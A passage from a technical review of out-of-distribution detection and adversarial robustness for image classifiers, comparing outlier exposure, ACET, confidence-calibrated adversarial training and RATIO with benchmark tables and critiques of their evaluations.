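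The外 choice of image collection mattered even more than which images were selected from it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the 300K images with a much larger set that they label INRC, OE's FPR95 fell from 0.471 to 0.100, and DOS reached 0.032. Size probably isn't the reason, since Hendrycks and colleagues lost little by limiting the size of their set.

Other methods blend images to get outliers of intermediate difficulty. MixOE mixes in-distribution images with outliers. It was designed for fine-grained tasks and hasn't done well on general ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 methods, reports CIFAR-100 AUROCs of 0.810 for MixOE and 0.883 for plain OE on outliers similar to the task, and 0.764 and 0.814 on dissimilar ones.

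### Does adding ACET's search help?

In Meinke and Hein's comparison, photographs were mostly better seed images for ACET than noise, but a CIFAR-100 network did worse with photograph seeds when tested on house numbers, classrooms (by 0.020) and blurred noise (by 0.034). On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, the choice of seed made almost no difference.

One possible reason is that a large ball around a photograph can contain recognizable task images, and a task with 100 classes has more such images that could fall inside it. However, the two versions of ACET seem to differ in more than their seeds. Meinke and Hein searched around noise in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3, while the photograph version apparently used the differently shaped ball from their own tests, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds.

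Their comparison of ACET with OE is more useful because both methods used 80 Million Tiny Images. The table gives AUROC on unaltered outliers.

| Trained on | Outliers | Ordinary training | ACET, photograph seeds | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 0.892 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
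| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred noise | 0.734 | 0.629 | 0.869 |

OE has the best result in every row, often by a wide margin. On the colour datasets, this version of ACET did no better than ordinary training, and usually slightly worse, despite using photographs. Jiang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 also favour OE. With INRC as the outlier set, ACET had an average FPR95 of 0.509 and OE 0.100, though ACET did beat ordinary training there.

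The search doesn't have to hurt results this much. Bitterwolf and colleagues' version of ACET, which searches smaller balls and uses a different loss, came within 0.02 of training on the same photographs without a search. ACET is also meant to keep confidence low under an adversarial search, which OE fails to do near noise. But for unaltered outliers, there seems to be no reason to prefer ACET.

### Outliers that belong to the task

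A web collection will contain some pictures of the classes the classifier should recognize. Removing CIFAR's images from 80 Million Tiny Images still leaves other pictures of dogs, and the classifier is then trained to have low confidence on them.

The formula for the best prediction shows how much harm to expect. Suppose 5% of the outliers are ordinary task images, distributed just like the training data, and the other 95% never resemble them. On a task image, the outlier density is then 0.05 times the in-distribution density. With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a certain label, the best confidence is

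$$\frac{1 + 0.5 \times 0.05/10}{1 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = \frac{1.0025}{1.025} \approx 0.98.$$

A little contamination should be nearly harmless, because the right class keeps by far the largest probability. It does more harm when the outlier set contains many images of a kind that is rare in the training data. If dogs in snow are as dense among the outliers as in the training set, the best confidence on them falls to $1.05/1.5 = 0.70$. A filter might then reject these images even though the classifier could label them correctly.

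Outliers that come with class names can be filtered more carefully. Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used a dictionary of word relations to drop 203 that were relevant to CIFAR. The remaining set, TIN-597, is the standard source of training outliers for CIFAR in their benchmark. Such filtering can remove too much, however, because the network learns where the task's classes end from the outliers that most resemble them.

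### Outliers that resemble the test

A more serious objection is that OE's scores may be high because the test outliers look like the training outliers. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that OE scored near the maximum on the usual small-image benchmarks but performed poorly on a larger one built from ImageNet. They measured distances between images in the network's feature space and attributed much of OE's success to overlap between the training and test outliers. For the larger benchmark, they had trouble finding an outlier set that covered the range of possible test images.

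Carelessly designed benchmarks make this worse. Zhang and colleagues admit that the training and test outliers in the first version of OpenOOD shared categories, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

An outlier set and a test set can also share something less obvious than a category. With INRC as the outlier set, OE's FPR95 in Jiang and colleagues' tests was 0.000 on two sets of shrunken scene photographs, LSUN-R and iSUN, compared with 0.457 and 0.486 with the 300K images. Zhang and colleagues exclude LSUN-R from their benchmark because its images contain obvious artefacts, and INRC may contain similar ones that the network learned to detect. That would not explain most of INRC's advantage, though, because leaving out both sets only raises OE's average FPR95 with INRC from 0.100 to 0.150, while the average with the 300K images stays at 0.471.

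*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues more generally that because training outliers come from a different dataset than the task images, the network can overfit to differences between the datasets instead of learning about unfamiliar objects. Hendrycks and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet results hint at this. Tiny ImageNet's images are cropped tightly around the object. OE's false alarm rate was 0.004 on scene photographs without such crops and 0.116 on other ImageNet classes, which were cropped the same way where possible. The ImageNet pictures also show objects rather than scenes, so the cropping may explain only part of the gap.

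Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the training and test outliers don't need to be close. They trained a house-number network with natural photographs as outliers, and its false alarm rate on icons and emojis fell from 0.114 to 0.003. This is a fair answer for a narrow task, where almost anything without digits counts as unfamiliar, but it is less convincing for broader ones. When they trained a Places365 network with pictures from ImageNet-22K as outliers, its false alarm rate on photographs from 69 other scene categories didn't improve (0.873 before and 0.875 after).

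The current benchmark shows the same split. Zhang and colleagues divide test outliers into near and far. For CIFAR, near outliers are photographs of other objects, and far outliers are digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-200, they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. The table gives average AUROC, and its last column gives the best result of any other method in their main comparison.

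| Trained on | Outliers | Ordinary training, confidence | OE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.945 |

OE has the best score on near outliers, normally the harder kind, in all three tasks, but never on far ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets for CIFAR-100, closely resembles the training outliers in TIN-597. On the other near set, CIFAR-10, OE had raised the AUROC of Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network only from 0.754 to 0.757. If OE helped as little here and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed around 0.80, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have reached about 0.97 to bring the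 average to 0.883. The large gain on near outliers for CIFAR-100 would then come almost entirely from Tiny ImageNet.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also supports this reading. It trained a CIFAR-10 network with photographs from TIN-597 as outliers. The network got better at detecting most kinds of new class, but not MNIST digits, which a person would easily recognize as new. This is probably because digits look so unlike photographs. The network also became less accurate on CIFAR-10 classes under changed conditions.

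### Larger images and outliers from inside the task

OE has had little success on the full ImageNet task, with 1,000 classes and images 224 pixels wide. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, its developers couldn't get it to work there, although it had worked on the 64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues excluded training outliers from their ImageNet-1K benchmark. They found it hard to collect photographs that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and knew of no method using training outliers that had succeeded at that scale.

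Much of the work on large images has therefore moved towards scores that need no special training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 such scores on 56 ImageNet networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors* and included no outlier training. They prefer these scores because they avoid compute-intensive retraining and don't require outliers in advance. No score was best for every network, so this approach still requires choosing a score to suit the network.

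Another response is to make outliers from the task's own data. *BootOOD* (2025) builds artificial outlier features from the network's features for in-distribution images. It argues that even a well-chosen external collection may miss the fine distinctions that matter near the task, and that training the classifier to handle a wide variety of outliers can reduce its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes two older methods of this kind, VOS and NPOS. VOS fits a distribution to each class's features and samples outliers from the distribution's low-probability regions. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), NPOS drops VOS's assumption that the features are Gaussian. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.877 for VOS, 0.898 for NPOS, 0.948 for OE and 0.880 for ordinary training.

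The order reverses on far outliers for ImageNet-200. NPOS had the best result in the main comparison, 0.945, while OE's 0.890 was slightly worse than ordinary training. Real photographs are thus much better training outliers than noise for small images, but for larger images they can work less well than artificial features, which use no outside images.

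## What if perturbed training images get uncertain labels?

The training outliers so far were noise, generated pictures or photographs of things outside the task, but they can also be made from the training images. An ordinary network may confidently classify a slightly altered photograph of a dog as a truck, and an adversarial search can make such an input from every training image. Low confidence on these inputs would be useful, but the altered picture still shows a dog, so it isn't obvious what target it should get.

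### Why the correct label extrapolates badly

Standard adversarial training, from which ACET took its search, uses the correct label. It minimizes the highest cross-entropy that any change $\delta$ within the epsilon-ball can cause on a training image $x$ with label $y$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big].$$

This rewards high confidence in the correct class throughout the ball. A common variant alters only half of each batch, which usually improves accuracy on clean (unaltered) images but gives somewhat less robustness.

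Adversarial training teaches a network to stay confident in an image's label throughout a small ball around that image. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) argued that this requirement can't sensibly be extended beyond the ball. A network can't stay confident that it sees a dog in every direction, because some directions lead to trucks and most lead to nothing recognizable. The training objective doesn't cover inputs outside the ball, and the network tends to stay confident there while its predicted class changes. On MNIST, adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 gave an error of 1.7% under attack at that radius and 100% at a radius of 0.4.

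Changes that are small by some other measure can also fall outside the ball. If the ball allows each pixel value to change by up to 0.03, its corners are $0.03\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.7$ away in Euclidean distance for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. An attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 2, which is only slightly larger, can change 100 values by 0.2 each, and the network was not trained on such changes.

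A uniform prediction is much easier to extend beyond the perturbation ball, since it is reasonable almost anywhere away from real images. Stutz and colleagues therefore train the network to become uncertain before the edge of the ball and hope that it stays uncertain outside it. A confidence threshold can then reject the altered images.

### The CCAT recipe

Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), changes the search and the target of standard adversarial training. One training step works as follows.

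1. Split the batch in half. One half stays unaltered and keeps its ordinary labels.
2. For each image in the other half, search the epsilon-ball for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class, $\max_{k\neq y} p_k(x+\delta)$. The search has 40 steps and starts either at the image itself or at a random change. It keeps a step only if confidence in a wrong class goes up, and otherwise reduces the step size.
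3. Compute the weight of the true label from the size of the change:

$$\beta(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}.$$

4. Give class $k$ the target probability $\beta(\delta)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + (1-\beta(\delta))/K$.
5. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on both halves.

The cross-entropy to this target is a mix of two losses that appeared earlier, the ordinary loss on the label and the loss that OE uses:

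$$\beta(\delta)\,\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big] + \big(1-\beta(\delta)\big)\,\ell_{\text{unif}}(x+\delta).$$

An altered image therefore counts partly as a labeled image and partly as a training outlier. With ten classes, the targets are:

| Size of the change | Weight on the label | Target, true class | Target, each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $0.05\,\epsilon$ | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
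| $0.1\,\epsilon$ | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| $0.25\,\epsilon$ | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| $0.5\,\epsilon$ | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Stutz and colleagues deliberately made the target nearly uniform over most of the ball. They wanted it to drop steeply near the image and then stay flat up to the edge, because a flat function is easier to continue past that point. The drop is very steep for colour images, where they set $\epsilon = 0.03$. A change of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, about 0.004, already lowers the target for the true class to 0.32. The size of $\delta$ is its largest change in any one pixel value, so altering a single value by 0.03 is enough to make the target uniform.

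The exponent of 10 came from rather noisy experiments. On SVHN, the error under one strong attack was 43.0% with an exponent of 1, 32.8% with 6, 42.3% with 8 and 38.5% with 10. On CIFAR-10, the error fell less erratically, from 72.4% with an exponent of 1 to 63.0% with 10. A steep drop in label confidence seems to help, but the exact exponent probably matters less than chance differences between training runs.

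### An example with two images

Stutz and colleagues also give an example in which adversarial training must make mistakes but CCAT need not. The only possible inputs are the numbers 0 and $\epsilon$. The input 0 always has label 2 and occurs with probability $p_0$, while $\epsilon$ always has label 1. A classifier can label both correctly, but each input lies in the other's ball.

Let $p_0 = 0.3$. In adversarial training, the search moves each input to wherever the network is worse at predicting its label. If the network separates the two inputs correctly, the search moves each one onto the other, where the network predicts the wrong label. Any difference between the two predictions only makes the worst case worse, so the best the network can do is predict the same probabilities at both. The loss is then

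$$-0.7\log q - 0.3 \log (1-q),$$

where $q$ is the probability of label 1. It is lowest at $q = 0.7$, so the network always answers 1 and errs 30% of the time. Training on half-altered batches has the same optimum.

Under CCAT, an input moved the full distance $\epsilon$ gets a uniform target. The input 0 then appears in the loss in two roles. As a clean input it has weight 0.3 and label 2. It is also where the search puts altered copies of the other input, which have weight 0.7 and a target of one half for each label. The best probability for label 2 at that point is

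$$0.3 + \frac{0.7}{2} = 0.65,$$

and by the same reasoning, the best probability for label 1 at $\epsilon$ is $0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85$. Both answers are right. The altered copies favour neither label, which leaves the clean images to decide.

The full proposition allows the label to keep some weight $\beta(\epsilon)$ at the edge of the ball. CCAT's optimum is error-free if

$$\beta(\epsilon) < \min\left\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right\},$$

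which is $3/7$, or about 0.43, for $p_0 = 0.3$. The actual recipe uses 0, so it always meets the condition.

Stutz and colleagues present this as a case where CCAT reconciles accuracy with robustness, but the proposition covers only error on clean inputs. An attacker can still move the input 0 to $\epsilon$, where the network predicts 1 with 85% confidence, higher than its 65% confidence on the unaltered 0. Any threshold that accepts both clean inputs would therefore accept the moved one too. Arguably it should, since the moved input is identical to a genuine example of the other class.

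The example also has no network, only two outputs that training can set freely, so it can't show how confidence behaves between the inputs or outside the ball, which was the reason for using uncertain labels. Photographs of different objects hardly ever agree to within 0.03 in all 3,072 values, so overlapping balls are unlikely to explain most of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on CIFAR-10.

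### Counting errors when the network can reject

A test of CCAT should give credit for rejection without rewarding a network that rejects everything. Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold on 1,000 held-out clean images, independently of any attack, so that it keeps 99% of those the network classifies correctly. On SVHN, CCAT's threshold is about 0.6.

They then attack each test image and test the network on both the clean and altered versions. Among images with at least one version the network accepts, robust error is the share with at least one version it accepts and misclassifies. Suppose a network rejects both versions of 20 out of 1,000 images, and accepts and misclassifies at least one version of 383 of the other 980. Its robust error is $383/980$, or 39.1%. With a threshold of zero, the network rejects nothing, so this is the usual robust error.

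The evaluation used seven kinds of attack that could change the whole image, some with many random starting points, and kept the most confident mistake found for each image. Some attacks used gradients, while others used only the network's outputs. The ordinary adversarially trained network could also reject images, using its own threshold.

The next table compares CCAT with adversarial training on half of each batch. Both methods trained only against changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and $L_2$ is Euclidean distance. All numbers are percentages, and lower is better.

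| Test | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, no rejection | 3.4 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| Clean error, with rejection | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $L_2$, radius 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| $L_1$, radius 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
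| Any change to 10 pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

On SVHN, CCAT does better than adversarial training in every row, and its advantage is largest for kinds of change that neither network trained on, as Stutz and colleagues predicted. Training on fully altered batches lowers the error of adversarial training at radius 0.03 to 48.3%, still above CCAT's 39.1%.

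The results on CIFAR-10 are less encouraging. CCAT does worse than adversarial training against the attack that both trained on, and at twice the radius both networks fail on over 90% of images. CCAT's low confidence evidently doesn't extend very far in the directions that matter most. It keeps a large advantage under $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks, but still makes accepted mistakes on more than half of the images.

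TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against consistent predictions on clean and altered images, had a robust error of 43.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03 and 81.0% at 0.06. Its robust error under $L_2$ attacks was 70.9%, which was worse than CCAT's. However, the TRADES network had about ten times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

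CCAT's clean error on CIFAR-10 is a more solid gain. Without rejection, the error was 8.3% for ordinary training, 16.6% for adversarial training and 10.1% for CCAT. With rejection, CCAT's error was 6.7%, lower than ordinary training's 7.4%, because CCAT's threshold removed more of its mistakes.

CCAT is robust only when it can reject inputs that fall below a confidence threshold. Without the threshold, attacks at radius 0.03 cause mistakes on 91.0% of SVHN images and 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for standard adversarial training. This is because CCAT doesn't train the network to classify altered images correctly. Standard adversarial training is therefore a much better choice for a system that must answer every time.

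### Distal examples

A distal adversarial example starts from a random image instead of a real one. The adversarial noise used to test ACET is the same kind of input, but Stutz and colleagues used plain uniform noise and, for colour images, a radius of 0.03 instead of 0.3. On SVHN, the threshold accepted 87.1% of these examples for an ordinary network, 86.3% for an adversarially trained one and 0.0% for CCAT. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 83.3%, 75.0% and 0.0%. On MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, the rates were 100% for the first two networks and 0% for CCAT.

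This transfer is striking because CCAT never trains on noise. Its low confidence near real images apparently extends to very different parts of the input space. Similarly, when Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a "2" into a "7", CCAT's prediction quickly became uniform along the way, while an adversarially trained network stayed confident throughout.

Distal examples may be a fairly easy test, though. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, accepted 0.0% of them on SVHN and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, even though its robust error on altered test images was 73.0% and 94.1%. The distal examples came only from PGD, so, as in the ACET tests, some searches may have failed just because the network's output is flat around noise.

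### Is the network just hard to attack?

The same doubt applies to altered test images, and the original experiments support it. On SVHN, the best single attack run gave CCAT a robust error of 23.6%, the next best gave 13.7%, and all the runs combined gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the best single run gave 52.1% and the combination gave 56.0%.

Combining runs adds little for adversarial training, as expected if each run finds nearly all the weak images. With CCAT, different runs found different weak images, so the combined total was well above that of any single run, and more runs would probably have raised it further. Stutz and colleagues correctly took this gap as a sign that CCAT is harder to "crack", but it also suggests that 39.1% is more like a lower bound than an estimate.

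CCAT's measured robust error on SVHN depended heavily on the number of search steps and the starting point. When the search started from the clean image, the error was 4.0% with 40 steps, 5.0% with 200 and 22.8% with 1,000. With 2,000 steps, it was 23.3% from the clean image but only 5.2% from a random starting point. The shape of the target may explain the effect of the starting point. Confidence changes quickly near the clean image, so the gradient there is informative. A random start usually lands in the flat region, where the network gives every class about the same probability and the gradient provides little direction for the search.

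*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that CCAT accepted 36.5% of adversarial examples from Stutz and colleagues' own attack with changes of only 3/255 (about 0.012), well inside the ball. The target at that distance is close to uniform, so the network had not fully learned it.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) introduces a stronger attack. The original attack maximizes confidence in whichever wrong class has the highest confidence at each step. The new one runs a separate search for every wrong class, tries several step sizes and starting points, and keeps the result with the highest confidence. It uses 200 steps per run instead of 1,000. Separate searches probably help because a tiny lead in confidence on the flat stretch no longer determines which class the attack targets.

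They retrained CCAT with its original settings and measured the percentage of images that the network handles correctly, meaning that it accepts and correctly classifies the clean image and no attack finds a point in the ball that it accepts but misclassifies. The threshold kept 99% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 95% on the other two datasets. Higher percentages are better here, and the last column gives results for standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

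| Dataset | Radius | CCAT, original attack | CCAT, stronger attack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 91.6 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 10.5 |

The attack removes CCAT's advantage on SVHN. At the larger radius, CCAT's score falls from 62.3% to 9.1%, and to 5.5% when a standard collection of other attacks is added. On CIFAR-10, CCAT scores far below adversarial training at the radius used to train both. The claim that CCAT generalizes to larger changes holds only on MNIST, where it scores 75.5% against 0.0% for adversarial training.

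Chen and colleagues tested only $L_\infty$ attacks, not the $L_2$ attacks behind the SVHN result of 29.0% against 99.4%. The 29.0% would very likely rise a lot under the stronger search. In their tests, CCAT kept its advantage on clean images. It correctly classified 93.2% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted, compared with 90.6% for adversarial training, and it rejected fewer images overall.

### A check that needs no attack

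A theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) could have raised suspicion about the SVHN result without any new attack. It states that a network which robustly detects attacks up to distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that needs no reject option and is just as robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

The construction takes a possibly altered image, searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If the altered image is within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean one, the clean image is among the candidates, so at least one candidate is accepted. Every candidate is also within $\epsilon$ of the clean image. By assumption the detector accepts no misclassified inputs that close, so any accepted candidate has the right label. Searching the whole ball would take far too long in practice,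 but the construction shows that a detector robust within $\epsilon$ implies the existence of a classifier robust within $\epsilon/2$.

Under the original attack, CCAT handled 62.3% of SVHN images correctly at a radius of 16/255. That implies a classifier with at least 62.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, where Chen and colleagues measured 45.1% for adversarial training and 52.0% for TRADES. So a small network trained to be unsure about altered images would have contained a more robust classifier than methods designed to produce one. This isn't impossible, but researchers should try a better attack before believing it.

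The check can miss an overestimate. CCAT's 38.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 implies an unremarkable result at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 47.6%, but the stronger attack cut CCAT's figure to 8.8%. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that the claimed results of 12 imply robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers.

### The price of rejecting tiny changes

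In all of these tests, a network can reject any altered image without penalty, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that rejection often has a downside. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over, even though it could have read the sign correctly.

They therefore also count a rejection as a failure when the change is below some fraction of the radius. With a fraction of 0.05, CCAT fails on every test image in SVHN and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with a threshold fails on 53.9% and 50.1%, almost the same as when rejecting a changed image never counts as a failure. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, some change of at most 0.02 makes CCAT reject.

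CCAT's target makes it nearly inevitable that the system will reject some images with tiny changes. On SVHN, with a threshold of about 0.6, the target for the true class falls below the threshold once the change exceeds $0.06\,\epsilon$, or about 0.002 per pixel value, so the network is trained to be uncertain about these images. An attacker who can't cause a wrong answer can still make the system refuse to answer, using changes that nobody would see.

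A fraction of 0.05 is less than half a brightness level, which an ordinary image file can't store. But CCAT also fails on every image with a fraction of 0.15, which is slightly more than one level, so rounding probably wouldn't prevent the failure. A smaller exponent would make the target drop less abruptly. At a tenth of $\epsilon$, an exponent of 1 gives the true class a target of 0.91 instead of 0.41. Stutz and colleagues chose the exponent with a test that had no penalty for rejecting altered images, so it didn't discourage a steep drop.

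Chen and colleagues' own method doesn't change the training targets. It takes an adversarially trained network, uses PGD to search near each new input for one with a different predicted class, and rejects the input if it finds one. With TRADES as the base, it handled 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, against 27.7% for CCAT, and it hardly ever rejected very small changes to images it could classify. However, each prediction on CIFAR-10 needs ten extra forward and backward passes.

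### Later methods

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) tries to fix a mismatch between how CCAT is trained and how it is used. Training adjusts the probability of the true class, but the threshold is applied to the largest probability, which on a misclassified image belongs to another class. The paper proposes adding a second output that learns to estimate the true class's probability, and using it to correct the confidence. This can be added to CCAT, but when Chen and colleagues tested it with standard adversarial training, it handled 48.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, slightly less than the 50.0% for plain confidence.

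*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) says CCAT is well calibrated on altered images, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy, since both are low. But the paper criticizes CCAT and a similar method for addressing overconfidence while often neglecting underconfidence. The rejected speed-limit sign is an example of underconfidence.

Soft labels have also become common in adversarial training for other reasons. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists methods that lower the label's confidence as the image is changed more, along with methods that take soft labels from a teacher network or from the network's own earlier predictions. One reason to use the network's earlier predictions is that networks can memorize hard labels on altered images and then lose robustness on new ones.

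*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions, allowing networks to reject inputs with high uncertainty. Several methods that improved accuracy under attack also made networks worse at assigning higher uncertainty to their mistakes than to their correct answers. A network can therefore make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of the remaining ones escape rejection. Testing without rejection would not reveal this problem.

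Their own method, evidential adversarial training, trains the network to give similar outputs on clean and altered images, rather than uniform predictions on altered ones. For each class $k$, the network outputs a number $\alpha_k \geq 1$, and the class probability is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum over all classes. With ten classes, the prediction is uniform if every $\alpha_k$ is 1, and raising one of them to 91 gives that class a probability of 0.91. During training, the method searches for the altered image whose $\log \alpha_k$ values differ most from those of the clean image, and a second loss term reduces the difference. If no $\log \alpha_k$ changes by more than 0.1, no class probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22.

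The method aims to keep accepting altered images that the network still classifies correctly and to make the network uncertain about those it gets wrong. Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of robustness and uncertainty on CIFAR-10 than earlier adversarial training methods. The factor of 1.22 isn't guaranteed for a trained network, because training only encourages the logarithms to stay close on the altered images that its search finds. The result therefore depends on the quality of the search, as it did for CCAT.

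## Can one network be robust on both its own images and outliers?

Standard adversarial training mainly makes a network robust on its own images, while ACET mainly makes it robust on outliers. Augustin and colleagues tested both methods on house-number classifiers, using attacks that could move a digit by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5 and an outlier by up to 1.0. The adversarially trained classifier labeled 68.1% of attacked digits correctly but could barely tell digits from attacked outliers (AUROC 0.511). The ACET classifier separated digits from attacked outliers well (AUROC 0.960) but labeled only 28.8% of attacked digits correctly.

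An attacker can defeat a classifier with a confidence threshold in three ways: change the predicted label of a task image, raise the confidence on an outlier until the classifier accepts it, or lower the confidence on a task image until the classifier rejects it. Many papers test only one or two of these attacks, so their numbers are hard to compare.

### RATIO

Augustin and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution), which minimizes

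$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|u-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} -\log p_y(u)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_2\le \epsilon_o} \ell_{\text{unif}}(u)\Big].$$

Both searches use Euclidean distance. For SVHN and the CIFAR datasets, the task radius $\epsilon_i$ is 0.25 or 0.5 and the outlier radius $\epsilon_o$ is 1.0. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change all 3,072 values of an image by 0.018 each, or a single value from 0 to 1.

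Each batch holds 128 task images and 128 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The adversarial search takes 7 steps around a task image and 20 to 40 around an outlier, where the ball is larger. Around task images, it maximizes the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. With only 7 steps, this found inputs with higher cross-entropy than maximizing cross-entropy directly.

In the table below, robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly when AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, changes them by up to distance 0.5. Each attacked outlier is the most confident input that a 100-step search with five restarts found within distance 1.0. Both AUROC columns are averages over six outlier sets. The number after each method's name is its task radius.

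| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, clean outliers | AUROC, attacked outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 0.889 | 0.574 |
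| CIFAR-10 | RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 0.956 | 0.836 |
| SVHN | OE | 97.6 | 0.3 | 0.996 | 0.182 |
| SVHN | ACET | 97.8 | 28.8 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| SVHN | Adversarial, 0.25 | 96.7 | 63.0 | 0.970 | 0.483 |
| SVHN | RATIO, 0.25 | 96.8 | 64.8 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 81.4 | 0.0 | 0.919 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 0.25 | 75.8 | 37.3 | 0.794 | 0.248 |
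| CIFAR-100 | RATIO, 0.25 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 0.869 | 0.545 |

On CIFAR-10, adding attacked outliers to adversarial training at radius 0.25 doubles the AUROC on attacked outliers and lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point. It also raises robust accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%, which is surprising because the outliers have no class labels. Under $L_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, which neither network was trained on, robust accuracy rises from 14.3% to 29.2%.

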